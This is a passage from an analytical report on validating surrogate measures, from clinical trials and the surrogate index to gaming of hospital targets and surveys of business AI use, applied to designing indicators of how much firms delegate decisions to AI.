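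The two can differ completely. Here are the results for two hypothetical surrogates, each tested in five trials:

| Trial | Effect on either surrogate (points) | Months of life gained, first surrogate | Months of life gained, second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The trial-level R² is 1 for the first surrogate and 0 for the second. Yet within every trial, patients with better scores on the second surrogate might live much longer, because good general health improves both the score and survival. A doctor could use the second surrogate to tell a patient what to expect, but a drug company couldn't use it to show that one drug is better than another. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (2024) makes the same distinction for blood cancers and calls the trial-level correlation vital for validation.

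*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024) contrasts two trial plans, only one of which provides trial-level evidence for its surrogate endpoint. That plan uses systolic blood pressure and cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials, which linked the effect of treatment on blood pressure to its effect on heart disease and death. The other plan uses arterial stiffness and cites its correlation with heart disease and death.

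A trial-level R² doesn't specify how large an improvement in the surrogate is large enough. Burzykowski and Buyse addressed this in 2006 with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would allow a confident prediction of some benefit. Suppose past trials suggest that patients gain half a month of life for every point of improvement in a surrogate, minus one month because of side effects, and that the errors in this prediction have a standard deviation of one month. The lower end of the 95% prediction range is then:

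0.5α − 1 − 1.96

This is above zero only if α exceeds 5.9 points. A surrogate that no available drug can improve by that much is of little practical use, however high its R².

Both measures depend on which trials exist. A surrogate that has reliably predicted outcomes for ten similar drugs may fail to predict them for an eleventh that works differently.

### How two good effects can add up to harm

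It seems natural to assume that if a drug improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves survival, the drug improves survival. Chen, Geng and Jia showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) that this can be false even for surrogates that meet several formal definitions. They called it the surrogate paradox. Here is a hypothetical example with 100 patients:

| Patients | Drug's effect on the surrogate | Effect of one surrogate point on survival | Drug's effect on survival |
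|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with condition A | +2 points | −1 month | −2 months |
| 50 with condition B | None | +3 months | None |
| Average | +1 point | +1 month | −1 month |

The drug raises the surrogate by one point on average, and each point adds a month of life on average, so the predicted effect is a one-month gain. The actual effect is a one-month loss, because the drug changes the surrogate only in patients who are harmed by that change.

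In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as questions to ask about any surrogate. Could the treatment cause harm without acting through the surrogate? Could the surrogate and the outcome be associated only because something else affects both? Could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on it? The example above is a case of the third, and CAST was probably a case of the first. These questions take little effort to ask, though answering them requires judgement.

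Statisticians have since tried to measure the risk. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists work on testable conditions that rule out the paradox and on limits to the share of individuals it could affect. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) uses an earlier study that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome to assess the risk that a treatment is harmful in a new study that records only the surrogate. A sector panel would usually be in the same position, with an indicator every quarter and a full audit only occasionally.

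### What regulators and payers accept

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug based on its effect on an established surrogate such as blood pressure. For serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but the company must then usually run a trial to confirm the benefit.

The two standards can involve different kinds of evidence. In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers want to use the near-absence of cancer cells after treatment as a surrogate for survival. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) applies the criteria from their submission. Under these criteria, a surrogate whose trial-level association falls short can still gain the lower status, "reasonably likely", if the odds of a good outcome are clearly more than three times as high in patients who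 respond as in those who don't. This association between patients is weaker evidence than a trial-level association.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes a framework that agencies often use when deciding whether to pay for treatments. It ranks the evidence for a surrogate endpoint at three levels. Level 3 is biological plausibility, level 2 is an association between the surrogate and the final outcome across patients, and level 1 is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome in randomised trials. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against relying on level 2 alone.

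In practice, the evidence for surrogate endpoints varies. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) reviewed a selection of NICE's cancer appraisals. One appraisal reported a trial-level R² of 0.777. Another cited a paper with a correlation of 0.89 between survival without recurrence and overall survival. A third cited only trial reports that gave no measure of association.

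There is also no agreed threshold for accepting a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a re-analysis of lung cancer trials, rated an R² above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.75 as very good and above 0.5 as good, but accepted a surrogate only if both kinds of R² were close to 1. Weir and Taylor think any cut-off should depend on context. They recommend using conditional approval more often, with a later review based on outcomes that matter to patients.

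### Ecology and job training

Philip Barton and co-authors argued in 2015 that ecologists could improve their use of surrogates by learning from clinical medicine. Most tests of indicator species measure whether places with more of one species have more of another, which resembles a correlation between a surrogate and an outcome across patients. But a manager who wants to know whether fencing out cattle helps beetles needs something closer to trial-level evidence. For example, ecologists could fence half the plots at each of 20 sites and check whether the sites where fencing increased plant cover most were also those where it increased beetle numbers most.

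Economists have a related method for predicting a policy's long-run effects. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets. The first, from an experiment, records several short-term results and who received a programme. The second records the same short-term results and the long-term outcome, but has no information about the programme. Analysts use the second dataset to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term results, and this prediction is the surrogate index. They then compare the average index in the experiment's treatment and control groups.

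Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. If other data show that the chance of finishing school rises by 0.4 percentage points for each maths point and 0.5 for each reading point, the predicted effect is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points. The method relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness. The groups in the experiment are comparable, as they are after random assignment.
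- Surrogacy. The programme affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results. This is Prentice's requirement, and it would fail here if small classes also taught patience and patience helped pupils finish school.
- Comparability. People with the same short-term results and the same background have the same expected long-term outcome in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s with nine years of follow-up. They used the experiment in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, but hid its long-term results. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

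| Estimate of the effect on employment over nine years | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual effect | 6.4 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters, carried forward | 11.7 |
| Index from six quarters | 6.1 |
| Index from one quarter | 1.1 |

Assuming the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice the actual figure, because the programme's benefits faded. The index based on six quarters of data came very close to the actual figure. But someone with only one quarter of data would have predicted almost no benefit, and nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the hidden results.

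The working paper by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), revised in 2024, also tested the assumptions. With one quarter of short-term results, the programme still had an unexplained effect of 5 points on employment, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters, only 0.2 points remained unexplained. Comparability did worse, because even with six quarters, employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere, a statistically significant gap. The prediction was still good, perhaps because a gap that is the same for the treatment and control groups cancels out when analysts subtract one group's result from the other's.

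One success doesn't validate the method in general. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, it underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have far more chances to test surrogates than doctors or governments do. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests an index that predicts 63-day results from 14 days of data, using 200 experiments at Netflix. The statistical conclusions from the index matched those from the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time, partly because many changes had no significant effect at either point. No change selected using the index turned out to be significantly harmful, but the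 index identified only 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days. For an early warning system, the 35% it missed would matter more than the overall agreement rate.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time, though they acknowledged a lack of systematic public evidence. In one exception, Facebook switched off several measures of content quality for a random group of users, including one that detected clickbait. A month later the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

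The participants agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments, and that a surrogate generally works only for the kind of change it was tested on. One gave the example of a platform where activity at 7 days had predicted activity at 60 days. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise 7-day activity without affecting 60-day activity.

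### A sign-off rule that backfires

A rule about AI could affect an indicator of delegation in the same way. In a hypothetical insurance office, staff and an AI system handle 1,000 claims a week, and the indicator is the share that the AI settles with no human step. The government then requires a person to sign off on every claim, and the office hires nobody new.

| Claims per week | Before the rule | After the rule |
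|---|---|---|
| Settled with no human step | 600 | 0 |
| Signed off without real review | 100 | 800 |
| Really decided by a person | 300 | 200 |

The indicator falls from 60% to zero, but actual delegation rises from 70% to 80%. Staff who used to examine 300 claims properly now spread their time over 1,000 and mostly approve whatever the AI proposes. This is a surrogate paradox of VanderWeele's first kind, because the rule affects the outcome through workload as well as through the indicator.

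The indicator might have passed every test before the rule took effect. Offices that settled more claims automatically probably did delegate more then, and a cheaper AI model would probably have increased both automatic settlement and delegation. Analysts would therefore need to validate an indicator separately for each kind of change, such as better models, lower prices and legal requirements.

A second measurement would help. Athey and colleagues discuss clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website reduces the error, because someone who clicked by mistake soon leaves. In the insurance office, the time per sign-off would show that staff could not have reviewed most of the claims.

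### What a first validation would need

The three levels of evidence carry over to delegation fairly easily:

| Level | Evidence that the indicator is valid |
|---|---|
| 3 | A reason to expect it to reflect who decides, and satisfactory answers to VanderWeele's questions |
| 2 | Units with a higher indicator also have more delegation when auditors check |
| 1 | Changes that raise the indicator more also raise audited delegation more |

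Researchers would first have to define the outcome and measure it somewhere. The outcome could be the share of decisions that no person really makes, estimated from same-day interviews and planted errors. To validate a leading indicator, they would also have to measure the outcome later than the indicator, for example by comparing the indicator six months after a change with an audit two years after the change.

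They would then need a substitute for separate trials. One option is a function within a firm, such as purchasing at one company. The firm could introduce a new AI tool in its offices one at a time, in random order, so that the offices still waiting would serve as a control group. The other option is a sector within a country, such as retail in Denmark. That is closer to what a panel has to predict, but nobody assigns AI tools to countries at random, and a recession could affect both the indicator and the outcome. The evidence from firms would be stronger but wouldn't show that a change in one sector predicts a change in another.

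Either way, researchers would need many units. An observed trial-level R² of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.90 with ten units, and still from about 0.42 to 0.79 with 40. Using eight sectors in each of ten countries would give 80 units, but they would provide less information than 80 independent ones because many of the firms would use the same AI models.

Each unit would also need a large audit. Suppose about 30% of decisions are delegated, and auditors check 200 decisions before the change and 200 after it in the offices that got the tool, and the same numbers in the offices that didn't. The estimated effect in each unit would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and 40 units would require 32,000 audited decisions. If the true effects differed by only a few points between units, random error would hide most of the pattern.

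Random error can also create a false correlation between the indicator and the audited outcome, because both will be high for a unit if auditors happen to sample an unusually automated batch of its decisions. To remedy this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each sample at random and using one half for the early measure and the other for the outcome. They also warn that companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are obviously bad, which leaves little evidence about harmful changes. For the same reason, a validation of a delegation indicator should include cases where firms took decisions back from AI.

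A surrogate threshold effect would then give the panel a practical standard, the smallest rise in its figure that would predict a rise at other firms. In the earlier hypothetical panel, delegation at other firms rose by 0.4 points for each one-point rise in the panel, with errors of 3 points. The panel's figure would have to rise by 1.96 × 3 ÷ 0.4, or 14.7 points, before the 95% prediction range for other firms excluded zero.

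### What researchers could do now

Reaching level 3 requires only people who know how each sector works, and reaching level 2 requires a single round of audits. If a few dozen firms agreed, auditors could compare software logs with interviews and the results of planted-error tests in two or three functions at each firm. If the logs were unrelated to who really decides, researchers could drop that indicator before building a panel around it.

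Reaching Level 1 will take years, but some of the data will be lost unless firms start collecting them soon. A firm about to introduce an AI tool can first audit a sample of decisions and then randomise which offices get the tool early, but once every office has it, there is no control group left. A sign-off rule would be a particularly useful change to test this way, because this kind of change is the most likely to move the indicator and the outcome in opposite directions.

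Researchers should also include a simple predictor for comparison in any such test. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. For delegation, the early measurement would be a small audit soon after the change. If it predicted the two-year result as well as an elaborate index of logs, prices and response times, a panel could use the audit instead.

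## How monitored sectors react to being measured

An early audit is a good predictor only if firms behave the same way whether or not they expect to be audited. Counting lichens doesn't change how they grow, but a firm on a panel can change its answers, records or conduct because it is being measured. Social scientists call this reactivity.

Animals can react to measurement too. The capture-recapture formula assumes that marked animals are as easy to catch as unmarked ones. Suppose a wood has 200 mice and an ecologist marks 60 of them. If being trapped didn't change their behavior, a second catch of 50 would include about 15 marked mice, and the formula would give 60 × 50 ÷ 15, or 200. If some marked mice have learned to avoid traps and only ten turn up, the estimate rises to 300. If they have learned that traps contain food and 25 turn up, it falls to 120. Unlike mice, firms can also react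 to how they expect the results to be used.

### Answering the same questions again

People who take the same survey repeatedly may start to answer differently, even if they have no reason to mislead anyone. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. The Current Population Survey, which produces the official US unemployment rate, interviews the same households several times. Among household heads who joined between January 2007 and June 2010, those interviewed before reported leaving the labour force more often than similar people in their first interview. This lowers the unemployment rate, because someone who isn't looking for work doesn't count as unemployed. If 80 people in a hypothetical labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 8%. If nobody finds a job but ten of the 80 now answer that they have stopped looking, the rate falls to 70 out of 990, or 7.1%.

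Repeated interviews don't always make people's answers worse. In the US Consumer Expenditure Interview Survey, each purchase people report triggers more questions, so they could learn to report fewer purchases to finish sooner. *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* found no sign of this among 10,416 people interviewed four times, and their later answers tended to be better.

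Questions can also change what people do. An interview before an election can make someone more likely to vote. A firm that has to report every quarter who checks the payments its AI system makes might discover that nobody does, and appoint someone. The panel would then understate delegation at firms outside it.

### Giving the answer that looks good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) looked for it in *Underreporting of AI use* by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. Reported use was about 30 percentage points higher for peers. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, points out that the students could have been hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both.

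Interviews suggest that concealment explains at least some of the gap. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) describes interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, some by closing tabs or dimming their screens. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but students who hide their AI use in this way are probably also willing to misreport it on a survey.

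Indirect questions might help a panel get more honest answers. A manager may not want to admit that her staff approve payments without reading them, but she might answer freely about other firms in her industry. However, she may know little about what those firms do. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that techniques for reducing social desirability bias sometimes fail because they confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

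### Targets in English hospitals

Reactions are stronger when the measurement has consequences. In what is now called Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track.

England's public health service is a well-documented case. From 2001, the Department of Health published yearly star ratings of the trusts that run public hospitals, and later of ambulance trusts. Managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 5.3% did. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The share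 was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence that some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulances had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found response times "corrected" to under eight minutes in a third of ambulance trusts. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, whereas in accurate records the number of responses declined unevenly from minute to minute. Trusts also defined "life-threatening" very differently, applying it to anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls.

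Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until A&E staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff while officials were measuring performance. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

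Officially, 96% of patients were seen within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a separate survey reported being seen that fast. Patients may misremember how long they waited. Still, the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the official figures suggest. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine.

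Gaming can occur even when most organisations are honest. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations did it. They also describe how Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. If a regulator told firms to cut AI delegation by a tenth from its current level, firms would have a similar reason to report a high starting figure.

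### Reorganising around the measure

An organisation can also change what it does so that an accurate count gives the result it wants. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described this in 2007 among American law schools, which compete in published rankings. Law schools almost universally break their rank into its components and work out which ones they can influence. Some set target numbers for applicants' test scores and grades, then design an admissions formula to reach them. The ranking then changes who gets in, even if the reported scores are accurate.

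A panel's definition of a single decision could lead firms to regroup their decisions to change the measured result. Suppose an AI system at a retail chain places 500 stock orders a week without review, and managers make 300 other decisions. The chain's delegated share is 62.5%. If its managers want a lower figure, they can have the AI combine the 500 orders into one weekly plan, which a manager reads and approves. The share falls to zero out of 301 decisions, although the AI still chooses every order. An auditor would be able to confirm that the manager had opened the plan. Analysts could reduce this problem by also recording the amount of money and the number of separate commitments in each decision.

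### When policy changes the relation

Even honest reporting from organisations that don't reorganise can become misleading once a government acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. Statistical relations often depend on how people make decisions, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people's decisions change, and the old relations may no longer hold.

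Suppose delegation among a panel of firms has consistently risen a year before delegation elsewhere. The government announces that once the panel's figure reaches 40%, firms will need a licence to let a new AI system make payments. When the figure reaches 35%, firms outside the panel rush to install such systems before the rule applies. The lead time shrinks from a year to a few months, even though no firm has filed a false report. Data from before the announcement can't show how large this effect will be, so analysts would need to estimate the lead time again after any rule tied to the panel's figures.

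### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was designed to track flu without asking anyone for information. It used people's internet searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, a figure that the CDC typically published two weeks late. Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms fit only because they were also popular in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which the engineers removed by hand. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which occurred outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model that year.

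In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the revised version of Google Flu Trends was estimating more than double the CDC's figure. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011, and its average error over that period was about 56% larger than that of a simple projection from older CDC data. The searches did contain useful information, since combining them with the older data gave an error a quarter smaller than the projection alone.

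Changes to Google's own search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than the one usually given, that alarming news in the winter of 2012/13 led healthy people to search for influenza. The news may have contributed, but the overestimates began more than a year before that winter and continued after it. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, which could turn a general search about influenza into one about treatments. In February 2012, it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell influenza from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. Google never published the 45 terms in the model, so outsiders couldn't confirm the cause.

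The measuring instrument behind Google Flu Trends changed because Google was improving its search product for other reasons. This wasn't strictly reactivity, because there is no sign that people searched in order to change the flu estimate. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stress that such faults aren't inherent in big data. Regular comparison with the CDC's figures could have corrected much of the error, but a panel on AI delegation would have no equivalent figures unless someone paid for audits.

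### From hiding AI use to advertising it

The answer that looks good can also change over time. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, suggests this may have happened with AI at work. When generative AI was new, companies worried about security, so employees and company representatives may have been reluctant to report using it. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of use that managers or IT departments didn't know about or hadn't approved. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to present AI as a way to improve efficiency, which would push up estimates from surveys of executives. Allen did not test this, and thinks most of the difference between surveys comes from whom they sample and how they weight the answers.

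A shift from hiding AI use toward falsely claiming it can look like growth in use. Suppose half of all workers use AI in each of two years. In the first year, a fifth of users hide it, so reported use is 40%. In the second, only a tenth of users hide it, and a tenth of non-users claim to use it. Reported use is then 45% plus 5%, or 50%, which is ten points higher even though actual use hasn't changed.

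The clearest recent evidence of exaggeration comes from companies that measure employees' AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, *The Pulse*, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to meet usage targets. According to Computing's *Tokenmaxxing*, one internal leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and closed in April 2026 after its data leaked. That total doesn't show how many of the tokens were used for useful work. Together, these reports show that software logs can also contain exaggeration, even though they seem more objective than survey answers.

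The practice spread beyond companies that build AI. According to Computing, JPMorgan reportedly tracks employees' use of AI tools on dashboards and sorts the employees into groups. A panel would probably include banks. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* says the trend peaked in spring 2026 and has largely begun to wane. A panel that counted tokens could therefore have shown a rise and then a fall in AI use that had little to do with how people worked.

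Whether workers hide or exaggerate their AI use probably depends on their employer. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that people may over-report at workplaces that want them to use AI, and Imas agrees that context matters. A single firm could do both if its executives boasted to investors about how much its AI does while assuring regulators that a person makes every important decision. Such a firm would overstate its AI use to a panel that asked only about adoption and understate it to one that asked only about delegation.

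Companies that sell AI have a further conflict of interest. They hold detailed records of how customers use their products, but high figures help them attract investors, and low figures may help them avoid regulation. They can skew the figures without falsifying anything, by choosing which ones to publish and how to classify each use. A product update can also distort the figures by accident, as it probably did at Google. If a new version of an AI system checks every invoice three times instead of once, usage could triple with no change in who decides to pay. A panel that relied on such data would need the company to announce changes in advance and, ideally, to run the old and new versions on the same sample of work.

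### What the remedies cost

Legal confidentiality removes one reason for firms to mislead. US law, for example, bars the Census Bureau from publishing answers that would identify a firm. But officials then couldn't intervene at a particular firm even if the panel found something dangerous there. The panel would also have to withhold some results, because if a sector had only two firms on the panel, each could work out the other's figure from the published average. Confidentiality wouldn't help if a whole industry expected its average to affect future rules, since every firm in it would then have some reason to report a low figure.

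Rotating the membership limits how long each firm has to get used to the questions. It also lets analysts measure conditioning by comparing new and experienced firms in the same quarter. If new firms report 20% delegation and similar firms in their second year of membership report 16%, repeated questioning may explain the difference, but the firms most willing to delegate may also have dropped out.

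Rotation makes trends less precise, however, because part of any change then comes from the change of firms. Suppose a firm's figures in successive quarters have a correlation of 0.9. Replacing a quarter of the panel each time makes the variance of the estimated change 3.25 times as large as it would be with a fixed panel, so the panel would need 3.25 times as many firms for the same precision. This follows from the formula for the variance of the change:

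variance of change = 2σ²(1 − *p*ρ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of firms, σ² is the variance between firms, *p* is the share of firms that stay and ρ is the correlation. One compromise would be to keep most firms for several years and replace a small group each quarter.

Payment records, software logs and other traces of ordinary business don't depend on anyone's answers, so they avoid panel conditioning and most social desirability bias. People can still game them, as happened with the token leaderboards. They also raise privacy problems and often don't record whether a person actually made the decision.

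Unannounced audits are the best protection against false records. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits and compare them to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are on. They criticize the "audit hole" in the English system, where nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings. When auditors spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

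Such visits are expensive, and firms that joined voluntarily could refuse them. If auditors visited a random tenth of the panel each quarter and recognised misreporting half the time, a firm that misreported for two years would have a 34% chance of being caught. Staff could raise that chance by telling the auditors what the firm was hiding. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors nearly always got a useful tip-off from a member of staff during a visit.

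Not tying penalties or rewards to the panel's figures would remove the strongest motive for gaming them. But penalties and rewards also make organisations act on the figures, and English waiting times might not have fallen without them. Even without formal rewards, some gaming may continue. Fortune wrote that it was unclear whether high token use earned Amazon employees much beyond "brownie points", but some of them inflated their use anyway. The panel would therefore have to hide each firm's results from the firm's competitors, and perhaps from most of its own staff.

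A government could have a statistics office run the panel and publish only sector totals, while a separate regulator enforced rules against particular firms using its own inspections and any reports firms were legally required to make. Firms would have more reason to game the regulator's figures than the panel's. If the two sets of figures began to diverge, as official A&E waits did from patients' reports, that would be a sign of gaming. Two systems would cost more than one, and the arrangement would work only as long as firms believed that the statistics office never passed their answers on.

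## Business and worker surveys of AI use as sentinel panels

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a large rotating panel of firms about AI and keeps their answers confidential. The survey doesn't measure delegation, but its record shows how well a panel of firms can track a fast change.

### A different sixth of the sample every two weeks

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups of about 200,000. The groups take turns receiving the questionnaire, one every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers all employers except farms. The Bureau also publishes results quickly. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that it collected answers about the two weeks to 4 October 2026 by 18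 October and published them on 22 October.

Most firms don't answer the Census Bureau's survey. About 10% did while it carried extra questions on AI, from November 2025 to February 2026, which still gave roughly 117,000 responses. A single two-week survey gets about 20,000 responses, so if 18% of those firms use AI, the random error is only about plus or minus half a percentage point. Nonresponse could cause a much larger error. If 18% of the firms that answer use AI but only 12% of the others do, the true rate at a 10% response rate is 12.6%, and the survey would overstate it by 5.4 points however many firms the Census Bureau contacted.

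The rotation also adds noise. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census data, shows AI use falling from 18.9% of firms in late January 2026 to 17.5% in the next survey. The drop probably came from the survey rather than from firms abandoning AI in two weeks. A different sixth of the sample was answering, and the extra AI questions had just ended, which may have changed who replied. That group's health care firms reported 18.1% in November, 18.6% in February and 20.2% in early May, each time at least three points below the next group. By late July the gap was half a point, so some of the earlier difference may have been chance. It is safer to compare each group with its own answers 12 weeks earlier, or to average six surveys.

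### Which firms use AI, and for what

Across all employers, AI use rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Willison's averages over the six surveys to that date were 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249. Every size group below 50 employees was between 21% and 24%.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use by sector, with figures collected up to 3 May 2026. Use was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Use in information and finance had not risen significantly since December, but the national rate then climbed by almost five points in the next five months. A panel of these two leading sectors would have given no clear warning of that climb, possibly because the samples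 were small. If 400 information firms answered a survey, the margin of error on a rate of 40% would be about five points.

The extra questions covered 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms with AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They used it least often in distribution, production and sourcing, so AI was still rare in the departments that choose suppliers and place orders.

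The questions about tasks come a little closer to measuring delegation. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the six months before the survey, AI had enhanced an employee's work at 44% of AI-using firms, introduced a new task at 11%, and performed a task that an employee used to do at 10%. That last group is about 1.8% of all firms. Within it, 7.1% said AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks, up from 2.4% in a similar set of questions two years earlier. The increase is large, but 7.1% of 1.8% is only about one firm in 800. The two groups of firms also aren't quite comparable, because the Census Bureau had widened its question about AI use in between.

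### Why one autumn gave 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025 whose headline figures look contradictory:

| Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 firms per survey (Census Bureau) | Share of firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| 5,000–6,000 individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
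| 1,032 executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Share of workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

Allen attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts and whom it samples. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ 56%. A large firm that adopts AI therefore barely changes the first figure but can add thousands of workers to the third.

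Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau's figure rises from 18% to 32% when weighted this way, still far below 78%. The mix of firms in the executives' survey isn't enough to explain the rest. Without any weighting, 69% of those firms used AI, while the Census rate for firms with at least 250 employees was 37% in spring 2026. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. The executives chose from seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. They may also know of uses that the person filling in the Census form doesn't. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI.

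Estimates of AI use also depend on the time period a survey asks about. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a separate household survey from March 2026, in which 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. But 30% of those users hadn't used it in the previous week, so about 39% of all workers had. The corresponding figure in the Real-Time Population Survey four months earlier was 35%. The gap between the two surveys shrinks from 14 points to about four when both count only use in the previous week.

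They agree even better on which sectors are ahead. These are Allen's figures for late 2025:

| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

Only finance and professional services swap places between the two surveys. Designers who want a list of early sectors could use either survey, but they shouldn't treat a sector as one unit. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Two people doing almost the same job often differ in whether they use it, so a handful of firms could easily misrepresent their sector.

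### Surveys outside the United States

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider version of the executives' survey, which put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, and 75% of executives expected their firm to use it within three years. More than 90% said AI had not affected their firm's employment in the past three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Surveying only managers would therefore produce a forecast in the opposite direction from surveying only employees.

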